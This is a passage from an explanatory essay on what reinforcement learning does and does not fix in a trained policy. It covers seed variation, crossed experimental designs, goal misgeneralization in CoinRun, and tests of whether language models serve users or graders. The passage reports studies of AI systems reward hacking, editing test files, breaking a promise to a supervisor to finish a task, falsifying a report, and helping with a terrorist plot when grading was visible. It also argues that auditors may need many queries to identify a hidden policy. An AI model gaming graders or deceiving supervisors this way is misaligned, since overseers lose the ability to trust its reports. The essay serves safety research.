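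One experiment suggests that even broad training can produce a strategy that the model uses only in some situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes work by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model learned to hack and cheat on many graded tasks. On requests that did not involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. It did help with such requests when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible. Signs of grading seem to have triggered the behavior it learned in training.

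This fits a reward-seeker that sees no reward at stake in ordinary conversation. It also fits a kludge with one set of habits for graded tasks and another for everything else. Testing the model with a grader unlike any in training might distinguish the two, because a reward-seeker should recognise the new grader, while a kludge whose habits depend on familiar signs might not.

### What variety leaves undecided

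More varied training can rule out many policies that would otherwise be optimal. Starting episodes in any cell did this on the five-by-five grid. A coding agent that has memorised solutions to ten tasks will score badly once training includes a thousand others.

The restriction is weaker for near-optimal policies, because one environment among many has little effect on the average reward. If all environments have equal weight and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the optimum cannot fail completely in any of ten environments, but it can fail completely in ten out of a thousand. A developer who adds environments and watches only the average may therefore overlook more bad behaviour. Checking the worst environments separately would avoid this.

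Even policies that do perfectly in every environment can follow different general strategies. Suppose a thousand tasks all have checkers that reward exactly what the user asked for. A model that does what users ask and a model that does what checkers reward give the same answers on all of them, and adding another 9,000 such tasks would not distinguish the models. Adding ten tasks with faulty checkers to the original thousand would distinguish them, but the second model could then earn up to 0.0099 more reward per task on average, so the added tasks would favour the behaviour that the developer does not want.

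*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that training determines motivations even less than it determines actions. The faulty checkers, for example, give an advantage to following the checker, which a reward-seeker, an influence-seeker and a schemer would all do. Adding more faulty checkers would increase the advantage all three have over the intended behaviour without favouring any one of them. Training could separate the reward-seeker from the influence-seeker only in situations where taking the reward reduces the model's later influence, such as the developers' offer of a high reward for harmful behaviour.

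## Experiments that separate reward, starting point and chance

Researchers can find out which of a policy's habits came from the reward, which from the starting point and which from chance by training again with one of these changed and the others held fixed. The finished policy alone is not enough to tell these sources apart. The easiest version of this experiment changes only the random seed. If the behaviour then changes, the reward and everything else the runs shared did not determine it.

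### Runs that differ only in their seed

Comparing such runs requires a measure of how differently two policies act. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, take the action probabilities that two runs give in the same situation, measure the difference, and average it over situations and over pairs of runs:

V = E₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ Eₛ [ D( πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s) ) ]

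The situations s come from the average occupancy of all the policies that the algorithm produces. D can be any measure of difference between distributions, and the experiments use a symmetric version of the KL divergence. An algorithm that always returned the same useless policy would have a V of zero, so V means little without the return. V also leaves out situations that none of the policies visit, such as those the taxi networks reached only after their fifth job.

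Hussing and colleagues trained two algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks, with 10 seeds each. Returns were high, but policies from different runs chose very different actions. The paper shows three policies from ordinary training on a task where a simulated cheetah has to run. One starts with a small hop, one walks first, and one makes a medium hop and then a larger jump.

Their remedy pulls every run towards the same reference policy, which chooses all actions with equal probability. Both algorithms already use an entropy bonus, so they choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the estimated return after taking an action and the temperature α sets the strength of the bonus. Two runs act differently only if their estimates differ by a lot compared with α. Hussing and colleagues proved that if the largest difference between the two runs' estimates is at most κα,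 for a constant κ, the KL divergence between their policies is at most 2κ.

Suppose run 1 assigns values of 1.0 and 0.8 to two actions, and run 2 assigns them 0.8 and 1.0. With a temperature of 0.05, each run picks its higher-valued action 98% of the time, and the divergence is 3.9. With κ = 0.1, the temperature rises to 0.2/0.1 = 2, so each run picks that action 52.5% of the time and the divergence falls to 0.005.

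In practice, a run has no access to other runs' estimates. But many algorithms of this type train two value networks, and the new method, Q-value expectile disagreement (QED), uses the disagreement between them instead. The temperature is high while the two networks disagree and falls as their estimates converge.

QED reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of about 100, and with a well-chosen setting the return did not fall. At the strictest setting, one algorithm lost about 5% of its return and the other more than 10%. All the cheetahs trained with QED began with a wide jump. Policies that act more randomly have a lower KL divergence even if they prefer different actions, so Hussing and colleagues also measured the distance between actions, which fell too. The task rewards were the same with and without QED, so the extra agreement came from the change in algorithm.

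### Partners from another run

Cooperative games offer a more direct test, because a habit that doesn't lower the score with a familiar partner can lower it severely with a stranger. In the card game Hanabi, players see one another's cards but not their own. They exchange a limited number of hints and work together to build a stack of cards for each colour, scoring at most 25 points. Training usually uses self-play, in which the same learner controls both players, so they can score well with any private code for their hints.

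Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, paired agents from separate runs of the same method, a test they call cross-play. Their base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), and one variant also had agents predict whether a card was playable.

| Training method | Score with its own partner | Score with partners from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
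| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the middle column differ by less than 0.2 points, and those in the right column by nearly 20. In one bad pairing, an agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard the first card", but its partner read it as "play the second card".

The score of 2.52 reflects differences in architecture as well as seed. The 12 SAD agents came from four network architectures with three seeds each, so 108 of the 132 possible ordered pairings joined different architectures. Hu and colleagues also tested a published self-play agent with partners that differed from it only in seed. It scored 20.99, but they had chosen it for its high cross-play score. Neither figure therefore measures the effect of the seed on a typical agent.

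Other-Play gives each player its own random relabelling of the colours in every training episode. A convention tied to a particular colour then fails during training, so the agent has to find one that works under any relabelling. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. An agent trained with Other-Play chooses the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that can be told apart from the others without prior agreement.

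Some arbitrary conventions survive the relabelling, such as using a hint about any colour to mean "play your fifth card". In three-player Hanabi, *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves but 17.36 when agents from separate runs played together. The gap was much smaller for the paper's own method.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) later got Hanabi agents from different seeds to cooperate almost perfectly without a special method. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, they trained the agents using PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, with an entropy bonus of 0.05, then made each agent always take its most probable action. These agents beat all the earlier specialised methods. Hanabi's scoring had not changed since 2020, so the earlier failures came from how the agents learned and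 were not required by the game's reward.

Comparing agents that differ only in seed might understate how much agents from different teams would disagree, because two teams rarely write the same code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, using Other-Play in the cooperative game Yokai. They made 22 implementations by changing details such as the number of layers, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each. Eleven implementations played too badly with themselves to be worth comparing. Among the other 11, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from a different one. The code changes added no detectable disagreement beyond that between seeds, at least for competent agents trained with this one algorithm.

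### Two comparisons of reward and seed in language models

Two 2026 studies trained language models on different rewards and repeated each with three seeds. They reached opposite answers about which matters more.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. One reward depended only on making the right decision. The other added a 30% bonus to a right decision if cutting the model's written reasoning short would have changed that decision. The bonus was meant to make decisions depend more on the reasoning.

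To measure this dependence, Mendi and Bent compared two ways of disturbing the reasoning. Before reward training, replacing the reasoning with neutral filler changed 40.3% of decisions, while keeping only its first half changed 27.7%. The gap of 12.6 percentage points indicates how much the content of the first half contributes. The table shows this gap after training.

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
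|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decision only | 0.046 | −0.070 | 0.110 | 0.029 |
| Right decision plus bonus | 0.080 | 0.110 | 0.063 | 0.084 |

A researcher with only the second pair of runs would report that the bonus raised dependence by 0.18, while one with only the third pair would report that it lowered dependence by 0.05. The choice of reward accounts for about 21% of the total variation among the six runs. If the rewards made no difference, splitting six runs into two groups of three would still account for 20% on average.

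The gap was also statistically significant in every run, including the one where it was negative. The significance test treats each conversation as a separate observation, so it shows that one trained model has a gap, but not that the reward produced it. For that question, each training run counts as one observation, so Mendi and Bent recommend comparing rewards across independent runs.

In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve programming problems, rewarding each program that passed every test whose input was shorter than some limit. With a low limit, slow programs also earn the reward because they fail only on large inputs, while with no limit a program has to be efficient too. They then tested all the models on the full set of tests. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three seeds for a model with 32 billion parameters.

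| Measure | Rewarded on inputs under 1,000 characters | Rewarded on all tests |
|---|---|---|
| All problems solved | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 |
| Hard problems: too slow or too much memory | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 |
| Hard problems: wrong answer or crash | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 |

The models have the same overall scores but fail in different ways. The reward accounts for about 95% of the variation in how often programs ran out of time or memory. All the runs began from the same fine-tuned model. After 400 training steps, models trained with different limits still failed in similar ways, but by step 3,600 their failures clearly differed.

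The match is less exact than the first row suggests. On the hard problems, the two kinds of failure total 54.8% under the loose reward and 57.7% under the strict one, so the loosely trained models probably solved a few more. The models also match only on the final test, not on the reward they trained on, because a slow program that earns 1 under the loose reward can earn 0 under the strict one. Since the two policies came from different rewards, this comparison doesn't show that a single reward can lead to both.

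The two studies are consistent. The rewards that Zheng and colleagues compared differ in how much reward they give slow programs, which is the behaviour in the table. Mendi and Bent suspect that their bonus did not reward what they intended, because a model could earn it by depending on the presence of some reasoning, whatever the content. How much the reward matters relative to the seed therefore depends on how differently the chosen rewards treat the behaviour being measured.

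### Agreement between runs can have other causes

If runs produce different behaviour, the factors they share were not enough to determine it. Behaviour that is the same across runs could come from optimisation pressure or from anything else the runs share. For example, the 19 wall-hugging agents on the grid may have behaved alike only because their code broke ties in the same order.

Network architecture can affect which strategies agents learn. Hu and colleagues used SAD and Other-Play to train agents with different networks on the same game with the same reward. Agents with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly with agents from other runs. With more complicated networks, different strategies appeared and cross-play scores fell.

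A pretrained model is an even larger shared influence. Ten runs from one checkpoint show how much results vary by chance, but not how they depend on the starting point. If all ten trained models answer in the same format, that may be because the checkpoint already used that format most often.

Forkel and colleagues show that training runs can even converge on the same policy when the reward does not favour it. In their example, two players each choose one of three actions at the same time, and both receive the amount shown in the table.

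| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Play 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Play 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best joint policies are for both players to choose action 1 or for both to choose action 2. Ordinary runs settle on one of these, and players from runs that settled differently lose 2 when paired. A strong entropy bonus keeps each player's probabilities for actions 1 and 2 equal. If both probabilities are p, either action earns an average of 2p − 2p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − 2p, while action 3 always earns 1. The players in every run therefore come to prefer action 3, so the runs agree completely, but their return is half the best one.

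Forkel and colleagues proved that in any cooperative game of this type, a strong enough bonus leads to the same policy from every starting point. Their proof assumes exact gradients, very small steps and a separate logit for every action in every history of play. As the bonus grows without limit, that policy approaches random choice and the reward's influence on it disappears. In Yokai, a bonus large enough to make all seeds agree produced extremely poor play, even when the agents always took their most probable action.

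### The crossed design

An experimenter can separate these causes by training agents with every combination of reward, starting point and algorithm. Two of each gives eight combinations, and training each with several random seeds shows how much chance contributes. Statisticians call this a crossed, or factorial, design.

Here is an invented example with one algorithm. The numbers are the rates at which trained models show some behaviour, averaged over five seeds.

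| | Start X | Start Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Reward B | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.55 |

The effect of the starting point is the difference between the column averages, 0.89 − 0.21 = 0.68. The effect of the reward is the difference between the row averages, 0. Someone who trained only from start X under reward A would have seen the behaviour in 90% of cases and might well have attributed it to the reward.

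The design also shows whether the effect of one factor depends on another, which is called an interaction. The two starts differ by 0.70 under reward A and by 0.66 under reward B. Each rate in the table is the overall average of 0.55, plus or minus 0.34 for the start and plus or minus 0.01 for the interaction.

Squaring these amounts divides up the variance. Suppose that runs with the same start and reward have a standard deviation of 0.05.

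| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.34² = 0.1156 | 97.8% |
| Reward | 0 | 0% |
| Interaction | 0.01² = 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| Seed | 0.05² = 0.0025 | 2.1% |

With only five seeds per combination, the estimates are uncertain. The reward effect has a standard error of about 0.02, so a true effect of 0.04 in either direction would be compatible with the measured zero. The interaction of 0.04 has a standard error of about 0.045, so it could easily be noise.

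An interaction can matter more than an average effect. In the three-action problem, one start gives the two equally good actions probabilities of 30% and 10%, and another start swaps them. Exact training eventually gives action 1 these probabilities:

| | Starts at 30% | Starts at 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural policy gradient | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

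The algorithm has no effect on average, but it changes how much the starting point matters. The difference between the two starts is 1 under ordinary policy gradient and 0.5 under natural policy gradient. An experimenter who looked only at averages would miss this effect.

The shares of variance depend on the conditions the experimenter chose and do not carry over to others. If an experiment uses two very different pretrained models and two nearly identical rewards, the starting point will appear to matter much more than the reward, and the reverse choice will have the opposite effect. The conditions should therefore cover the range relevant to the question, such as the rewards a developer is seriously considering.

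The random seed for a small agent usually sets its initial weights as well as the sampling during training. To separate these effects, an experimenter can save several sets of initial weights and train from each set several times with different sampling seeds. Variation among runs from the same set is then due to chance during training, and variation between sets is due to the initial weights.

### Controls

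Even a clear difference between two rewards leaves open how the reward acted, and three controls help to narrow this down.

The first experiment replaces the real reward with a random one. In GRPO, an experimenter can shuffle the rewards among the eight responses in each group, which keeps the number of rewarded responses the same but removes the link between a response and its reward. If a behaviour rises from 50% to 90% with real rewards and to 85% with shuffled ones, most of the rise did not depend on which responses earned the reward. This control is essential for language models because random rewards alone can greatly improve some of them, as they did with Qwen.

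A second control is to compare policies at the same return. Suppose training from start X reaches a 95% success rate and training from start Y reaches only 70%. Some of the difference in behaviour may be due to one policy being better at the task. The experimenter can instead compare saved versions of the models that succeed equally often. Their success rates have to match closely, because behaviour can keep changing after the reward has nearly levelled off, as in the three-action example. If training is faster from one start, matching also means comparing runs of different lengths, so the comparison at equal training time is worth reporting too.

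Discarding weak runs is a cruder way to match agents on reward. Wolski and colleagues discarded half their implementations, so they could test whether competent agents coordinate, but not whether a new team's agent is likely to be competent.

The third control selects for reward without using gradients. For a language model, the experimenter samples many responses from the starting model and discards the failures. In the three-action example, this raises the probability of action 1 from 30% to 75%, while ordinary policy gradient had raised it to 98.6% when the reward reached 0.999. Selection for success therefore accounts for 45 percentage points of the rise, and the remaining 24 come from the way the algorithm updates the policy.

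With a small network, researchers can instead draw random weights until one set succeeds, as in the guess-and-check experiments with image classifiers. Both methods fail when success is very rare, because they produce hardly any successes to compare with the trained policy.

### Adaptation, chance and history in bacteria

Biologists faced the same problem before machine-learning researchers did. A trait may be common because natural selection favoured it, because the ancestors already had it, or by chance. Biologists can rerun the evolution of bacteria from frozen ancestors and measure how much selection, ancestry and chance each contributed.

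*Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution* (Travisano, Mongold and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments that separated these three influences. Populations in the same environment reached similar fitness regardless of their earlier history or later chance events. Cell size, which was only weakly correlated with fitness, depended more on history.

Travisano (1993) ran one such experiment for a doctoral dissertation, starting with twelve populations of bacteria that had already adapted to glucose. Their fitness on another sugar, maltose, varied widely. Travisano founded three new populations from each and let all 36 evolve on maltose for 1,000 generations. Adaptation to maltose was almost five times as important to final fitness as ancestry, and ancestry was three times as important as chance.

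In reinforcement learning, the environment corresponds to the reward, the ancestor to the starting point and the replicate to the seed. Fitness corresponds to the return, and cell size to a behaviour that hardly affects the return. A biologist who measured only fitness would have concluded that history soon stops mattering, and a developer who finds that every starting model reaches the same return has similarly learned little about whether the models behave alike. The bacteria are only an analogy, since mutation and gradient descent produce new variants in very different ways, but the method of separating the causes applies directly to reinforcement learning.

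Smith, Smith and colleagues (2022) later crossed the factors more fully in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*. They took four natural strains of *E. coli* and made three altered versions of each by adding one of three mutations. The four original strains and 12 altered versions then evolved for 2,000 generations in four environments, with three replicates each, for a total of 192 populations.

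Chance had little effect, with one exception. The strain had a large effect on final fitness, and in two of the four environments it contributed more than adaptation. But the strains differed in fitness at the start. When Smith and colleagues analysed the change in fitness instead of its final level, the strain mattered less and the added mutation mattered more. In three of the environments, the effect of the added mutation on this change also depended on the strain.

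The same choice arises in the invented example. If start X already showed the behaviour 85% of the time before training and start Y 15%, then training raised the rate by 4 percentage points from X and 6 from Y. The starting point explains nearly all of the final difference but almost none of the change, because training mostly preserved a difference that already existed. If both models had shown the behaviour half the time before training, then training would have pushed them apart, and the final difference would need another explanation. An experimenter therefore needs to measure the behaviour both before and after training.

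History can also consist of earlier selection. In *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection*, Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues (2021) took bacteria that had evolved with one antibiotic, in either biofilms or unstructured cultures, and exposed them to antibiotics of another type. A language model trained in several stages has this kind of history, and a crossed design can vary an early stage while keeping the later ones fixed.

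In 1994 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a test of adaptationism, the view that natural selection alone is enough to explain most traits. They distinguished the claim that selection played some part in a trait's evolution from the stronger claim that all other influences can be ignored. To test the stronger claim, a biologist builds a model that includes only selection and uses it to predict the best value of the trait. The claim passes if the prediction fits the measurements and individuals do not differ significantly in how well they fit it. For adaptationism to hold, the stronger claim would need to pass for most traits.

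Applying the test to trained policies means checking whether a model that includes only the reward predicts the behaviour, and whether separate runs all match the prediction. On the five-by-five grid, such a model correctly predicts the length of the agents' paths but not their preference for the walls. Both checks are necessary, because the players who all chose action 3 under a strong entropy bonus agreed with one another but did not match the best joint policy.

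### What a full design would cost

Based on figures from Zheng and colleagues, one run of reward training without tools took about 44 hours on 256 H100 processors for their 32-billion-parameter model, or about 11,300 processor-hours. A design that crosses three rewards (two real and one random) with two starting points, two algorithms and five seeds needs 60 runs. Those runs would take about 676,000 processor-hours, or 110 days on the same 256 processors. At an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour, they would cost about $1.4 million, and far more for a frontier model.

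This leaves out the second starting point. Pretraining another model of that size would usually cost much more than the reward training. An experimenter could instead use two checkpoints from the same pretraining run, or fine-tune one checkpoint on two sets of documents, but both options cover a narrower range of starting points.

Another way to save money is to train only half the combinations. With two rewards, two starting points and two algorithms, four well-chosen combinations out of eight are enough to estimate each average effect if the factors don't interact. But the estimated effect of the reward then includes any interaction between the starting point and the algorithm. That interaction was large in the three-action problem. It seems safer to run the full design on a small model and repeat a few of the most informative combinations on a large one. This is practical because small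 models need little hardware. Mendi and Bent ran their experiments on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

Several groups have carried out parts of such a design with language models.

| Study | Rewards | Starting models | Algorithms | Runs per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Three | Two | One | 3 |
| Mendi and Bent | Two | One | One | 3 |
| Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues | One | Several, with rarer or more common habits | One, with several group sizes | 10 |
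| Mao and colleagues | Random | Two checkpoints | One | 16 |

The table lists only the runs that the groups repeated with different seeds in their main comparisons. None of the four groups varied the reward, the starting point and the algorithm together. Zheng and colleagues came closest to testing each reward from each starting point, and their results suggest that the effect of the reward depends on the starting point. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the loose and strict rewards led to different kinds of failure only on hard problems, while with a 7-billion-parameter model the difference already appeared on problems of medium difficulty. The two models also differ in size, family and fine-tuning data, so the comparison cannot show which of these was responsible.

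## Testing which policy a trained model has learned

Comparing many training runs shows what a training process tends to produce, but a developer usually has one finished model and wants to know which of the reward-equivalent policies it follows. The simplest test is to list the candidate policies, find a situation in which they would act differently, and see what the model does in it.

Testing the model in a new situation where the candidate policies would behave differently can separate them quickly, unlike the score. Suppose one candidate would turn left in 90% of trials and another in 10%. One left turn multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by 9, and three independent left turns multiply them by 729.

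### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of this kind in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, so a policy of going to the coin earned the same reward as a policy of running to the right.

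The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained from different seeds did the same.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. The trained agents missed it less often. The coin therefore seems to have had some influence on them, and "runs right and ignores the coin" only approximately describes their policy.

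Moving the coin did not rule out another possibility, that the agents were heading for the end wall, which had always been beside the coin. To test this, the researchers let agents pass through the wall. In all 114 trials in which an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

The training method used a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward. Its estimates were highest just before the wall and about the same whether or not a coin was visible. Someone who inspected the network and relied on these estimates would have wrongly predicted that the agents would stop at the wall.

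A test can also reveal a preference the developer never thought about. In another game, the agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, so following the colour and following the shape earned the same reward. When the researchers offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead, the agents went for the gem 89% of the time.

### How many training levels must separate the candidates

If a test shows that a model has learned the wrong policy, the obvious remedy is to include similar situations in training. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it, and moving it more often helped further. A maze game required more variation. Its agents had learned to go to the corner where the cheese always was, and they kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in a fairly large region around it.

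*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) relates goal misgeneralization to the set of near-optimal policies. An unintended policy loses little return if it seldom conflicts with the intended one. When returns lie between 0 and 1, it stays near-optimal as long as the share of training levels with a conflict, α, is no larger than the tolerance ε. For example, if the coin is moved in 1% of levels, running right lowers the average return by at most 0.01.

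This shows that training could still produce the unintended policy, but not whether it will. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore trained agents in three maze games, varying how often the two policies conflict, from 0.001% to 10% of levels.

| Game | Unintended policy | Share of levels needed to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Find cheese that is usually in one corner | Go to the corner | about 10% |
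| Find cheese that is usually on a dish | Go to the dish | about 1% |
| Collect keys to open chests | Collect more keys than needed | about 10% |

The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold. A smaller share might have worked even in CoinRun, since Langosco and colleagues tested nothing between 0% and 2%.

Developers can also search for the informative levels automatically. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that estimate the agent's regret on each level, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible score, and train more often on levels where regret is high. When the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of levels, every version they tried produced agents that went to the cheese. But estimating regret requires knowing how well the agent could have done, and one version estimated this from the agent's own best result on the level. That version did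 worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests, where agents rarely did well by chance on the informative levels.

### Serving the user or serving the grader

A language model may have learned to do what its users and developers want, or to do what it predicts its grader will reward. The two policies look alike as long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, so a test has to use situations where the grader rewards something different.

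An easy way to test which policy a model has learned is to write a prompt in which the user's request conflicts with what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test in which the user asks for an odd number, but a block of metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training answered 4.

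If the model had sided with users, the result would have been hard to interpret. A capable model may not believe the prompt's description of the grader, or may recognise the conflict as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users, as a model that serves its users would, but because it thought graders would reward this.

Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's beliefs before the test. They use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and manuals that all treat some false claim as true. The documents describe what someone prefers but never show an AI acting on that preference, so the model can't copy the behaviour from them.

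The claims concern small matters of programming style that make no difference to whether a program works. One is whether to build a list in Python with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make two copies of the model.
2. Train one copy on documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
3. Train the other copy on documents in which the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
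4. Give both copies the same programming tasks, which mention neither preference, and count how often each uses comprehensions.

The measure of reward-seeking is the first copy's rate of using comprehensions minus the second's. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 60 points in the grader's favour. If the model tends to use comprehensions regardless of what the grader or its users prefer, both copies might use them in 90% of programs, and the gap would be zero. If the model follows its users' preferences, the gap is negative.

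An earlier version of the method taught the model about only one party at a time, and it failed. Højmark and colleagues tried it on a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When the model learned that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions, it inferred that the leadership must want them too. A model that serves its users might likewise adopt the grader's style because it assumes users share the grader's taste. Giving the two parties opposite preferences in the documents prevents this inference.

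### What the method found in o3 and gpt-oss

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. They compared four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. EU law was the control, because it should have little influence on a programming model. They tested each of the six pairs of parties on three matters of style and in two directions, which required 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint.

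Averaged over 14 programming tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever of the other three parties opposed the grader. The gaps between those three parties changed much less. The grader's advantage clearly grew on some tests, but its advantage over users probably shrank on one that combined programming with an ethical dilemma.

A further experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model needed a restricted editing tool to finish a programming task, but to get access it had to promise a supervisor never to use the tool. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and broke it.

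| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

A model that served the leadership would have done the opposite, breaking its promise more often when the leadership wanted the task finished. The late checkpoint followed the grader whether that meant lying or being honest. In a second test, where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

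The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before the fine-tuning, so that rate doesn't mean the documents taught the model to lie. Its behaviour changed because it learned that the grader rewards honesty. A developer who saw only the 9% might well have concluded that the model was honest.

The method also found larger shifts towards the grader in models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research had trained two openly available models on programming tasks scored by automatic tests, and both had learned to edit the test files. The average shift on comprehensions rose from 33 points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b after this training, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the training seems to have taught the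 models something broader than how to edit them.

### How far to trust the measurement

To check the method against known answers, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the favoured party for all three. On three other tests, it was correct for the versions that favoured the grader and the leadership, but wrongly showed the version that favoured users as leaning slightly towards the grader.

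Højmark and colleagues attribute the error to this version's training. The original model already leaned towards the grader, and when asked directly whom it served, this version named users in only 82% of answers, while the other two versions named their own party in 94% and 99%. This explanation is plausible, but a method biased towards the grader would produce the same error. The training did move the measured gap towards users compared with the original model, so changes in the gap are better evidence than its absolute size, which also depends on how convincing the documents about each party are.

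The change in o3 could have causes other than reward-seeking. Later checkpoints mentioned the planted preferences more often in their reasoning, so they may have remembered the documents better. If better recall were the whole explanation, the gaps between users, leadership and EU law should have grown too. Højmark and colleagues also recalculated the gaps using only responses that recalled a preference correctly, and the grader's advantage still grew. This check is limited because on ten of the 14 tests it kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses.

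Another possibility is that o3 came to find it more believable that graders care about programming style than that company leaders do. The late checkpoint rated the documents slightly less realistic than the early one did for all parties, which counts somewhat against this idea, though a model's ratings may not reflect how deeply it absorbed each claim.

Random variation between fine-tuning runs is probably too small to explain the main results. When Højmark and colleagues repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. The five sets of documents overlapped by more than 80%, so fully independent repeats would probably vary more. The four checkpoints also all came from one reinforcement-learning run, so the experiment cannot show how often such training increases reward-seeking.

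A gap near zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model doesn't follow its grader, or that it failed to absorb the documents or recall them during the task. More capable models may also notice that the documents are false. One of the researchers behind *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, replying to a reader of the forum version, expected that training on fake documents might stop working for this reason.

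Even a large gap leaves several candidates. A reward-seeker and a schemer would both follow the grader. Redwood Research adds a model that wants to be deployed regardless of its reward, which might also follow the grader if it expected the grader's verdict to affect its deployment.

### How many tests an auditor may need

The tests so far compared a few candidates that act differently in many situations. Testing is much harder when there are many candidates and each differs from the rest in only one place. Shihab and colleagues proved how much harder for their environment, where each of M equally rewarded candidates acts unusually in a different corridor.

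In this model, an auditor knows all the candidate policies and has to find out which one a developer has deployed. For each query, the auditor chooses a situation and learns exactly how likely the policy is to take each action there. The auditor can query any corridor without waiting for the policy to reach it, but each query reveals only whether the policy acts unusually in that corridor.

Let b be the largest number of candidates that give an unusual response in any one situation, which is 1 in the corridor environment. If all M candidates are equally likely, an auditor who makes n queries identifies the right one with probability at most

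(nb + 1) / M

The proof takes three steps:

1. The n queries can expose at most nb candidates. The deployed policy is one of these with probability nb/M, and the auditor may then identify it.
2. Otherwise, which happens with probability (M − nb)/M, every response has been normal. At least M − nb candidates remain, and nothing distinguishes them, so a guess is right with probability at most 1/(M − nb).
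3. Multiplying the two probabilities in step 2 gives 1/M, and adding the nb/M from step 1 gives the bound.

With 1,000 corridors and b = 1, an auditor who makes 100 queries succeeds at most 10.1% of the time, and 90% success takes 899 queries. If each query could rule out half of the remaining candidates, ten queries would be enough. In the corridor environment, the capacity (the number of bits needed to specify one near-optimal behaviour) is log₂ M. Each extra bit doubles M and roughly doubles the number of queries, which is why Shihab and colleagues call the problem exponentially hard.

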